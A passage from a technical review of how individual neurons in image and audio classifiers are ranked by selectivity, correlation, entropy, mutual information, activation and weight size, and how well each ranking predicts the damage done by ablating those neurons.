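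### Selectivity and overall damage

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared neurons' selectivity with the damage caused by ablating them in three kinds of network. Their MNIST networks had hidden layers of 128 neurons. They calculated each neuron's selectivity on the test images, set its activation to zero and measured the rise in test loss. They compared the two measures using the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between their ranks. A value of 1 would mean that ablating the more selective of any two neurons always raised the loss more.

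On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the damage ranks. Many highly selective neurons caused minimal damage when ablated. In a single network with 256 hidden neurons, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight. Dead neurons may also have raised the correlation slightly, because they have zero selectivity and ablating them does no damage.

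In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and ablation damage was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective channels again did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information and suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network.

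Part of the overall pattern reflects differences between layers. Selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional networks, while ablations did more damage in early layers in all three kinds of network. When neurons from different layers are ranked together, ablating the more selective ones will therefore tend to do less damage. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) develops this objection, which the next section discusses. However, mixing layers cannot explain the negative correlations within the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

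Ranadive and colleagues later compared a selectivity ranking with random order. They trained ten 50-layer networks on ImageNet and ablated channels cumulatively within each of four successive blocks of layers. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random in the first three blocks, but more damage in the last. In the first three blocks, selectivity was therefore worse than random selection at finding the channels these networks relied on.

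Ablating selective channels did more damage in the first few passes through the training images than it did later, though in the first three blocks it was still less harmful than random ablation. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are remnants of crude shortcuts that the network used at the start of training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already questioned the need for selective neurons in *Selectivity considered harmful*, where they trained networks to have fewer of them. A later section discusses that experiment.

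### Damage to the class a neuron prefers

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reported in 2018 that selective neurons matter when damage is measured for each class separately. The bed channel described earlier is one example. Another is a channel that responded to waterfalls, whose ablation lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent. In the last convolutional layer of the same place classifier, more than half of the channels lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 per cent when ablated, but overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 per cent.

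The study confirmed that ablating more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy. But when it measured damage by the largest drop in accuracy on any one class, ablating channels with higher selectivity or class correlation did more. Barrett and colleagues replied that this second relationship was fairly weak, at about 0.22, and that many highly selective channels were unimportant even for single classes.

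Class correlations were more useful for predicting which class ablation would damage most. The study trained a simple classifier to predict this class from all 365 of a channel's class correlations, using channels from three copies of the network. On channels from two other copies, it was right 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for picking a class at random. The selectivity scores did almost as well, at 38.1 per cent. Most predictions were still wrong, so a strong association with a class is a useful but unreliable clue to a neuron's role.

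Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting some selective neurons improved overall performance. They deleted neurons one at a time from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, each of which has 4,096 neurons. The correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19 in the first layer, but only about −0.1 for both networks in the next. Deleting one highly selective neuron lowered AlexNet's total loss by 0.051 per cent, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293 per cent.

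Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 AlexNet neurons that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the loss. Deleting such a neuron typically made the network worse on the neuron's preferred class and slightly better on the other 999 classes. The harm to the preferred class is more informative, because some improvement on the other classes was bound to appear among neurons chosen for lowering the overall loss when deleted.

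The improvements were tiny and were in loss rather than accuracy. Kanda and colleagues also used only the five images in each class that the network handled best, so the results may not hold for harder images. The experiment also did not show that a network performs better without selective neurons. When the researchers deleted many neurons at once, networks that kept a mixture of more and less selective neurons had higher top-5 accuracy than networks that kept only one kind.

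The per-class and overall results are compatible because, when all *K* classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

If removing a selective channel lowers accuracy by 23 points on one of 365 classes and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. Removing a less selective channel that lowers accuracy by half a point on every class reduces overall accuracy by 0.5 points. The selective channel therefore ranks far higher by largest drop on a single class but lower by drop in overall accuracy. If removing it also slightly improves accuracy on other classes, overall accuracy can fall even less or rise.

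This explanation is much weaker for MNIST, where each digit makes up about a tenth of the overall figure. If the most selective neurons in the MNIST networks had been vital to their preferred digits, the correlation between selectivity and overall damage should have been well above 0.095. It is more likely that the correlation was low because neurons that respond to the same digit are redundant. Differences between the two hidden layers may also have masked a relationship within each layer.

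Meyes and colleagues came closest to a per-digit test on MNIST. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST and two other networks on Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. For every neuron, they computed the selectivity index and a matching index of how much more its ablation damaged one class than the rest. They then placed neurons with similar activations close together on a map and coloured it by each index in turn. The patterns did not match, and the researchers concluded that no single measure adequately describes a neuron's role. They compared the maps by eye and did not report the correlation between the two indices, so the strength of the per-digit relationship on MNIST remains unknown.

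*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses an entropy-based score to find class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model. Ablating 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz changed the model's accuracy on particular genres, while ablating random neurons had no effect. On a second set of recordings, random ablation had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. These comparisons with random ablation support a link between class-specific neurons and class-specific damage.

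*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports a less favourable result for neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image corruption. Restoring only the 36 selective neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image compared with six control sets, even though the neurons closely followed a statistical property of the speckle. Speckle is not a class, so the result is more relevant to selectivity in general than to digit rankings.

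### Correlation as a filter in current work

Researchers still use correlation to decide which neurons to study. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, studied classifiers of crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. Such classifiers can often name the class from a small patch of background, and the researchers wanted to know which visual properties of those patches activate the hidden neurons. They examined three layers in each of four kinds of convolutional network and chose 50 neurons per layer in three steps:

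1. They dropped the quarter of neurons whose activations varied least across the patches.
2. They ranked the rest by the absolute correlation between activation and the network's confidence in its answer, and kept the top 100.
3. They kept the 50 of those 100 whose activations varied most.

Dropping the low-variance neurons first removes constant neurons, for which the correlation is undefined. The last step favours neurons with large outputs, because variance, unlike correlation, depends on the scale of the activations. The correlation step removes a much larger share of neurons in some layers than in others. It keeps 100 of 1,536 neurons in the deepest layer of one network, but 100 of 192, just over half, in the shallowest layer of another.

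Correlation with confidence is a different criterion from correlation with the digit class. If a classifier is equally confident about every digit, a perfect seven detector has no correlation with confidence, so a filter based on confidence would reject it. The same filter might keep a neuron that responds to clear handwriting of any digit. It therefore selects neurons associated with the network's confidence, which may not be the neurons that distinguish the classes.

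Dalal and colleagues chose the neurons using 70 per cent of the patches and tested their descriptions on the other 30 per cent. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a type of visual feature, 27.4 per cent passed. The researchers describe no control group of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear from the pass rate whether the three-step selection found neurons that are easier to describe than others in the same layer. Repeating the analysis with 50 randomly chosen neurons from each layer would answer that question. They also describe no ablation. They acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence the network's decisions, and they propose testing this by altering the image features.

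## Ranking by entropy and information about the class

Class correlation misses relationships between a neuron's activation and a digit that are not roughly linear. Information-theoretic scores avoid this limit because they depend only on how often each range of activations occurs with each digit. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (revised 2021), Amjad and colleagues tested three such scores: activation entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity. In the first hidden layer of most of their ReLU networks, removing high-scoring neurons did more damage than removing random ones. When they ranked the neurons of both layers together, this difference disappeared, and in some networks reversed.

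### Activation entropy

To compute a neuron's entropy, the experimenter sorts its activations into bins and finds the share of images, $P(t)$, that falls in each bin *t*. Activation entropy, in bits, is then:

$$H(T_j) = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 P(t)$$

Entropy is 0 if every image falls in the same bin. With *B* bins, its maximum is $\log_2 B$, reached when the images are spread evenly over them. Entropies computed with different numbers of bins are therefore not comparable.

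The simplest scheme uses two bins. For a ReLU neuron the natural boundary is zero, so $T_j$ records only whether the neuron is on or off. If it is on for a share *q* of the images, the formula becomes:

$$H(T_j) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A neuron that is on for half the images has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. One that is on for an eighth of them has $\tfrac18 \times 3 + \tfrac78 \times 0.193$, or about 0.54 bits. A neuron that is on for seven eighths of the images has the same entropy, since swapping "on" and "off" leaves the formula unchanged.

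Low entropy suggests that a neuron has little influence, because an output that hardly varies cannot distinguish many images, but there are exceptions. If activations are sorted into two bins, on and off, a perfect seven detector has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because it is on for just a tenth of MNIST images. A neuron that is always on has zero entropy, even if its activation ranges from 0.5 to 5 and the next layer uses those differences.

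Amjad and colleagues found that more than half of the neurons in the second hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had zero entropy. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy, so they cannot all have been dead, and some appear to have been always on. The researchers suggest that the size of the neurons' activations carried information that was lost when the activations were sorted into two bins. Alternatively, zero ablation itself may have lowered accuracy, as it can for a neuron with a constant positive output.

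High entropy does not mean that a neuron is useful for classification. Suppose a neuron is on for thick pen strokes and off for thin ones, and half the images of every digit have thick strokes. Its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for an on/off neuron, but its activation does not help distinguish a three from an eight.

### Mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity

Mutual information corrects for variation that has nothing to do with the digit:

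$$I(T_j;Y) = H(T_j) - H(T_j \mid Y)$$

The term $H(T_j \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains among images of the same digit. For the thick-stroke neuron, this term is still 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. For the seven detector, the term is zero because the neuron is on for every seven and off for every other digit, so all 0.47 bits of the neuron's entropy are information about the class. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a neuron with low entropy has low mutual information, while one with high entropy may have any amount up to that limit.

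Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and an on/off neuron can provide at most 1 bit. It provides the full bit only if it is always on for five digits and always off for the other five. A neuron that detects only one class provides less, and the amount falls as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class has a mutual information with the class of only 0.011 bits.

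Amjad and colleagues proposed Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity so that such specialists would not rank low:

$$S_j = \max_k \sum_t P(t \mid k)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid k)}{P(t)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the neuron's behaviour on digit *k* departs from its behaviour over all images. Mutual information is the average of the ten divergences, weighted by how common each digit is, and KL selectivity is the largest of them. KL selectivity is therefore never lower than mutual information, and if either is zero, so is the other. These invented on/off neurons show how the three scores differ when all ten digits are equally common:

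| Neuron | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for every seven, off otherwise | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Off for every seven, on otherwise | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| On for five digits, off for the other five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On for 80% of sevens and 20% of every other digit | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| On for half the images of every digit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
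| On for every image | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mutual information ranks the neuron that responds to five digits first, while KL selectivity ranks the seven detector first. Entropy gives the five-digit neuron the same score as the neuron that is on at random. A neuron that is silent only on sevens gets the same scores as one that responds only to sevens, so, unlike correlation, these measures don't require a choice between signed and absolute values.

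Because KL selectivity uses only each neuron's largest divergence, it can favour one digit. If sevens are especially easy to detect, most of the top neurons may be seven detectors, and a network that kept only those would fail on the other nine digits. Amjad and colleagues suggest keeping all the divergences for each neuron and selecting a set of neurons that covers every class.

The choice of bins can matter too. The previous section described a neuron that outputs 1 on every seven, 0 on half of the other images and 2 on the rest, and whose correlation with seven is zero. With a separate bin for each output, its mutual information is 0.47 bits, the same as a perfect seven detector's. With only two bins, "on" and "off", it falls to 0.09 bits, because the neuron is also on for half of the other images. Extra bins require more images for a reliable estimate. Two bins and ten digits give only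 20 counts, and with 12,000 validation images a neuron unrelated to the digit would typically score about 0.0005 bits by chance. Amjad and colleagues used two bins because, they reported, using more did not significantly change their results.

### The ablation experiments

Amjad and colleagues trained the standard 784-100-100-10 network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a smaller 784-20-20-10 network on FashionMNIST, and two networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Each design had a ReLU version and a sigmoid version, and they set the boundary between bins at 0.5 for the sigmoid version. They trained each version without regularization (measures against overfitting), with a penalty on large weights, with dropout, and with dropout plus batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values during training to a standard mean and spread. They trained 50 networks for each combination, or 35 for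 CIFAR-10.

They then removed neurons cumulatively from the bottom or the top of each ranking, usually by setting their activations to zero, and compared the test accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number at random. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. A positive number means accuracy was higher than after random removal.

| Network | Layers ranked | Score | Neurons removed | Lowest first | Highest first |
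|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, weight penalty | Both | Entropy | 101 of 200 | −0.2 | not given |
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Both | Entropy | 101 of 200 | −51.2 | not given |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, dropout | Both | KL selectivity | 125 of 200 | +0.3 | not given |
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | First only | Mutual information | 80 of 100 | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight penalty | First only | KL selectivity | 80 of 100 | +15.2 | −30.7 |
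| MNIST, sigmoid, weight penalty | First only | Mutual information | 80 of 100 | +10 | −11 |

A useful ranking should give a positive gap when the lowest-ranked neurons are removed first and a negative gap when the highest-ranked are removed first. None of the whole-network rankings in the table does this. With a weight penalty, removing low-entropy neurons was no better than removing random ones, and with dropout it was far worse. Removing neurons with little mutual information gave the same pattern, and both scores also did worse than random in the sigmoid networks. Ranking by KL selectivity made little difference in either direction.

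When only the first layer is ranked, the gaps have the expected signs. In the full-size FashionMNIST networks trained with a weight penalty, mutual information had the strongest relationship with damage and entropy had the weakest. Entropy's weaker relationship is expected because it does not use the class labels.

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance variation among networks. For both first-layer gaps in the MNIST dropout networks, the researchers report a *p*-value of 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With 50 networks, the test gives this value when the difference has the same sign in all of them. But the first-layer gaps were measured after 80 of the layer's 100 neurons had been removed, so they are weaker evidence about which ten neurons to remove or study.

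### Why ranking both layers together reverses the result

The scores rise with depth. In the MNIST dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any neuron in the second layer, so nearly all of the lowest-scoring neurons in the whole network were in the first layer. Removing them caused the collapse described earlier.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox: a relationship that holds within each group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Six invented neurons are enough to produce it:

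| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost on ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 2 | First | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| 3 | First | 0.15 | 8.0 |
| 4 | Second | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Second | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Second | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Within each layer, removing a neuron with more information about the class always does more damage, so the rank correlation between information and damage is 1. Over all six neurons it is −0.54, because every second-layer neuron has more information than every first-layer neuron but does less damage when removed. Removing the three least informative neurons would therefore delete the whole first layer.

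Amjad and colleagues argue that this explains why Morcos and colleagues found that ablating neurons with more mutual information did less damage. They conclude that experimenters should not compare these scores across layers, and that anyone using them to prune a network should do so one layer at a time.

Gutknecht and colleagues have since measured the same kind of reversal with other scores, using ten MNIST networks with the three five-neuron layers described earlier. The rank correlation between damage and the size of a neuron's outgoing weights was 0.12, 0.57 and 0.28 within the layers, but −0.40 when all 150 neurons were pooled. For Taylor saliency, which uses the slope of the loss to estimate a neuron's effect, the correlations were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 within the layers and −0.30 when pooled. Several of the within-layer values are too small to distinguish from chance, but both pooled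 values are clearly negative. The researchers attribute the negative values to differences in scale between layers.

It may seem odd that individual neurons become more informative with depth, since a layer as a whole can never contain more information about the digit than the layer before it. The two facts fit together if deeper neurons increasingly carry the same information. Amjad and colleagues inferred this redundancy from their ablation curves, and Gutknecht and colleagues measured it by dividing the sum of the single-neuron informations by the information in the whole layer:

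$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_j I(T_j;Y)}{I(T_1,\dots,T_n;Y)}$$

The ratio is 2 for a layer made up of two identical neurons. In all ten MNIST networks, the ratio was lower in the first of the three equal-sized layers than in either deeper layer. Neither deeper layer had a consistently higher ratio than the other, so redundancy did not always increase from one layer to the next.

### Networks in which the rankings fail

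Redundancy also limits how useful the rankings are within a single layer, because the choice of neurons matters little when the remaining ones can replace almost any that are removed. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, Amjad and colleagues found no clear difference between ranked and random removal. In the dropout networks, removing 80 random neurons from the first layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than removing 80 random neurons from the second.

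In sigmoid networks, the results depended on the value that replaced the removed neurons' activations. The modest gaps in the table come from replacing activations with their means. When the researchers used zero instead, the relationship was weak and changed with the training method. With dropout, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest entropy left accuracy 42.8 points lower than random removal did. A sigmoid neuron whose output stays close to 1 has zero entropy, so setting it to zero greatly changes the input to the next layer. This may explain the result, although the researchers did not test it.

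Batch normalization combined with dropout removed most of the relationship even in ReLU networks. Removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest KL selectivity was no different from removing random ones, and removing the 80 with the highest differed by only 13 points. The researchers suspect that their use of two bins explains this, because batch normalization directly changes the activation values and may make zero a poor boundary between the bins.

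In a narrow layer, the relationship between a neuron's score and the harm done by removing it can reverse. In the small FashionMNIST networks trained with dropout, removing first-layer neurons with high KL selectivity did less harm than random removal, and removing those with low KL selectivity did more. Amjad and colleagues suggest that in a layer of 20 neurons, each one has to help with several classes rather than specialize. In 2019 they had also reported that KL selectivity predicted harm poorly in the second layer of the full-size FashionMNIST network, where removing the lowest-scoring neurons did more damage than random removal. Their 2021 account describes the relationship in that network as positive for all three scores.

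In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with a weight penalty, removing the roughly 70 active neurons destroyed the ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. This success may be less impressive than it looks, because the scores had mostly separated active neurons from dead ones, which any measure of activity could do. In the first layer, random removal did less harm than removal by mutual information or KL selectivity, in either order. The researchers think neurons there may be informative only in combination, which no score computed one neuron at a time can detect.

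Cen (2023), in *Using information theoretic metrics to study the importance of individual neurons*, repeated the MNIST test on sigmoid networks with two or three hidden layers of 200 neurons each, using mean replacement. Removing neurons with low entropy or mutual information across the whole network again lowered accuracy sharply. In the last hidden layer, removing neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity lowered accuracy less than removing those with low values. Cen suggests that overfitting or features shared between neurons may be the cause. Cen does not report averages over repeated networks, so the result is weak evidence for a true reversal, but it agrees with the finding that these scores are poor guides in the last layer of an MNIST classifier.

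### Information that the rest of the layer lacks

A ranking can account for redundancy by using the first term of the damage formula given earlier, the information that a layer loses with the neuron. Gutknecht and colleagues express this loss as a share of the layer's total information about the digit and call it the neuron's vulnerability:

$$v_j = \frac{I(T_j;\,Y \mid T_{\text{rest}})}{I(T_1,\dots,T_n;\,Y)}$$

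In the MNIST networks with five-neuron layers, the rank correlation between vulnerability and the accuracy lost on ablation was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers. It was 0.72 over all 150 neurons, so pooling the layers did not reverse the relationship. The study did not test ordinary mutual information on the same neurons, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from allowing for redundancy.

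Vulnerability also sets a minimum on the damage. By Fano's inequality, a classifier of ten digits with error rate *p* can have at most this much uncertainty left about the digit, in bits:

$$\varphi(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + p\log_2 9$$

Suppose that ablating a neuron removes 0.5 bits of information about the class that no other neuron in the layer carries. Setting $\varphi(p)$ to 0.5 gives a minimum error rate of about 5.8 per cent, even if the later layers are retrained. The actual damage may be much greater, because the later weights are also mismatched to the altered layer.

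The score is hard to estimate in wider layers. Gutknecht and colleagues rounded activations to eight levels, so the other four neurons in a layer could form at most 4,096 patterns. In a layer of 100 on/off neurons, the other 99 could form more than 10²⁹ patterns. Almost every image would probably have its own pattern, so under simple counting those 99 neurons would always appear to determine the digit, and each neuron in the layer would appear to add nothing.

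### Topological entropy

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, proposed an entropy score with the opposite interpretation, in which low entropy marks a good neuron. It applies to the channels of a convolutional network, whose output for an image is a grid of numbers. They reasoned that a channel that detects a class's common features should produce a similar spatial pattern for different images of that class. They compute the score, which they call feature entropy, for one channel and one class:

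1. They treat the channel's grid as a table of connections between points, in which the number in row *i* and column *j* is the strength of the link between points *i* and *j*.
2. They add the links one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and record the step at which the first hole appears. A hole is a closed loop that triangles of linked points do not fill in. They call this step the birth time.
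3. They repeat this for about 100 images of the class and compute the entropy of the birth times.

If the first hole appears at almost the same step for every image, the entropy is low and the channel is considered effective. A channel that outputs almost nothing may never form a hole. If fewer than a tenth of the images produce one, the method assigns the channel a high entropy so that the lack of output does not count as consistency.

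Halving all the weights that feed a layer halved the example channel's total activation but left its feature entropy at 1.87. Such rescaling also leaves the on/off entropy of ReLU neurons unchanged, provided that the biases shrink too, because the same activations remain zero. Feature entropy was less reliable at separating trained from untrained channels. In VGG16, a 16-layer photograph classifier, the trained channel scored 1.87, while untrained channels averaged 2.87 with a standard deviation of 0.22. In a 34-layer network of another design, the trained channel scored 1.71 and untrained channels averaged 2.08 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so some untrained channels probably scored as low as the trained one.

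For the ablation test, Zhao and Zhang removed the 512 channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer in order of rank and measured accuracy on one ImageNet class, partridges. To rank the channels, they divided each one's feature entropy by the share of images that produced a hole, which favours channels that respond to most of the class. When they removed the best-ranked channels first, accuracy on partridges reached zero after about 38 removals. The loss rose to 12.32, above the 8.71 they measured with every channel removed, so the remaining channels were pushing the network towards wrong classes.

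Removing the worst-ranked channels first raised accuracy on partridges from 54 per cent to 100 per cent by the time 96 per cent of the channels were gone. Accuracy then fell to zero as the last few were removed. A network that called every image a partridge would also score 100 per cent on partridges, so the rise does not mean that the network had become a better classifier. Zhao and Zhang therefore repeated the test for all 1,000 classes with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images of the class and to all other images. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.9 per cent to 94.5 per cent with feature entropy, compared with 92.8 per cent with total activation and 91.7 per cent with class selectivity. These are gains in telling one class from the rest, and the network may have lost its ability to recognize the other 999.

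Feature entropy had no clear advantage for shrinking a whole classifier. Zhao and Zhang averaged the score over 100 classes, removed half the channels in every convolutional layer and retrained the network. Accuracy fell by 0.42 points, compared with 0.38 for class selectivity and 1.03 for total activation. They compared feature entropy with five other rankings but not with a random order, so it is unclear how well a random choice of channels would have done. The method also cannot rank neurons in the standard MNIST network, because a fully connected neuron outputs a single number and has no spatial pattern to measure.

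## Ranking by activation strength, noise response and weight size

The simplest rankings need no class labels. An experimenter can rank neurons by how strongly they respond to images or, without using any images, by the size of their weights. Both methods are common in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Both depend on the scale of a neuron's activations or weights, which may have little to do with what the neuron contributes.

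### Mean, variance and how often a neuron fires

Three scores summarize neuron *j*'s activations $t_{ij}$ on *N* images:

$$\bar t_j = \frac1N\sum_i t_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac1N\sum_i (t_{ij}-\bar t_j)^2, \qquad f_j = \frac{\#\{i : t_{ij}>0\}}{N}$$

The first is the mean activation and the second is the variance. The third is the share of images on which the neuron fires, meaning that it outputs more than zero. It is useful for ReLU neurons but not for sigmoid neurons, which always output more than zero. These invented neurons show how the scores differ when all ten digits are equally common:

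| Neuron's output | Mean | Variance | Share of images on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on half the images of every digit, 0 otherwise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 on every image | 0.90 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.88 on every seven, 0.78 otherwise | 0.79 | 0.0009 | 100% |
| 5 on every seven, 0 otherwise | 0.50 | 2.25 | 10% |

Always-on neurons rank high by mean activation because every image adds to their average. A seven detector is active on only a tenth of the images, so it ranks last by mean even though its output on sevens is by far the largest in the table. Ranking by variance puts the seven detector first and the constant neuron last, but the third neuron scores almost zero even though it also separates sevens perfectly. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) proposes multiplying a channel's mean activation by its entropy, which gives a constant neuron a score of zero.

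The best score also depends on the kind of ablation. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* justifies its ranking by the error that mean replacement introduces. When a neuron's output is replaced by its mean, the average squared error in that output equals its variance, so removing the neurons with the lowest variance causes the least error. With zero ablation, the average squared error is $\bar t_j^2 + \sigma_j^2$, so a large constant output also adds to the error. If neurons are ranked by mean and ablated to zero, removing the top ones may therefore do the most damage simply because it shifts the next layer's inputs.

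This argument concerns the error in the neuron's own output, which may differ from the error in the network's output. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises its mean activation tenfold and its variance a hundredfold, but the network still computes the same function. Multiplying the standard deviation by the size of the outgoing weights gives a score that this rescaling does not change.

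*Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing the neurons that most often output zero. Rescaling does not change how often a neuron outputs zero, but this rule could remove the most specialized neurons first. A neuron that fires on every seven and no other digit outputs zero on about 90 per cent of MNIST images. With 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that detects a single class would output zero on 99.9 per cent of images.

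Hu and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. They trimmed the second convolutional layer, which had 50 channels, and the first fully connected layer, which had 500 neurons. In each round they removed neurons whose share of zeros was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, then retrained the network. The first round left 41 channels and 426 neurons. Accuracy fell from about 99.3 to 98.75 per cent and returned to 99.29 after retraining. The retrained network still scored 99.26 per cent after four rounds, with 24 channels and 252 neurons.

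These results support the ranking less than they seem to. When Hu and colleagues trained a network with only 303 neurons in the fully connected layer from new random weights, it reached 99.18 per cent accuracy, so a smaller network could do the task almost as well without keeping any neurons chosen by the ranking. They report no comparison with random removal. *Recovering from Random Pruning* reports that in larger image networks, random pruning was not much worse after retraining than pruning by mean activation or weight size.

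### Putting layers on one scale

Activation scores are also hard to compare across layers, because activations in one layer may range up to 20 while those in the next stay below 2. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, corrected for this by dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer:

$$\hat s_j = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{m \in \text{layer}} s_m^2}}$$

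They then tested how well each score predicted damage by removing each channel of a network in turn, recording the absolute change in loss, and calculating the rank correlation between that change and the score. The table shows the correlations for VGG-16 adapted to recognize 200 bird species, and for AlexNet on ImageNet. A random ranking had a correlation of 0.0.

| Score | Birds, within layers | Birds, all layers, unscaled | Birds, all layers, scaled | ImageNet, within layers | ImageNet, all layers, unscaled | ImageNet, all layers, scaled |
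|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Share firing | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Weight size | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Activation times slope of the loss | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

On the bird task, scaling nearly doubled the correlation for mean activation. Without scaling, activation scores favoured the middle layers, while weight size favoured the first ones. On ImageNet, however, scaling lowered the correlation for weight size from 0.67 to 0.44, perhaps because it also removed real differences between layers. The formula also favours narrow layers. If all the neurons in a layer have equal scores, each gets a scaled score of 0.22 in a layer of 20 but 0.04 in a layer of 500. Ranking each layer separately avoids both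 problems.

Activation strength predicted damage moderately well on birds but hardly at all on ImageNet, where weight size did much better. This may be because the bird network had first learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. It probably kept many channels that birds rarely activate, which a measure of activity would easily find. An MNIST network trained from scratch has no channels left over from earlier training, so the ImageNet result may be the better guide, although neither network is much like a small digit classifier.

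### Activation on one image or one digit

"Local activation" has no standard definition. It can mean a neuron's activation on one image, $t_{ij}$, or its average over the images of one digit, $\mu_{jk}$. *NeuCEPT* (2022) uses "locally" in the second sense, for neurons that matter to one class of inputs. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (2017) ranks neurons for a single image by correlating each neuron's activation with the network's output across many slightly noisy copies of the image.

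Another local score is how often each neuron fires for each digit. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports these counts for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons. It calls a neuron "digit associated" if it fires at least twice as often for one digit as for any other. In that network, 104 neurons met this criterion, compared with 222 in a network trained with some wrong labels. The training method can therefore change how many neurons appear to specialize, even when the layer width is the same.

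A neuron can activate strongly on an image without supporting the network's answer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, even when its influence on the answer is negative. For example, a neuron that is highly active on an image of a seven may be evidence for a one.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested activation as a score on an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 channels. For each of 100 images, they took the ten channels with the highest scores, ablated them one at a time and measured the drop in the network's score for its first-choice class. The correlation between activation and this drop was 0.07. When they scored channels by activation multiplied by the slope of the output, it was 0.92. They caution that removing one channel at a time is almost the same calculation as that product, so the test favors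 it. The low correlation for activation may also be partly due to comparing only the ten most active channels, whose scores may have differed little. Even so, it suggests that activation does not usefully rank the most active channels.

A ranking from a single image can still work for a whole class if the score is good. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), the researchers ranked channels using one photograph of a Birman cat, then removed 70 per cent of them while classifying every Birman test image. They scored each channel by how concentrated the image reconstructed from it was in one region, rather than by activation strength. The probability given to the right class was 0.61 when they removed the highest-ranked channels first, 0.88 when they removed the lowest-ranked first, and 0.83 on average over 50 random orders.

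### The most active neurons and the most selective ones

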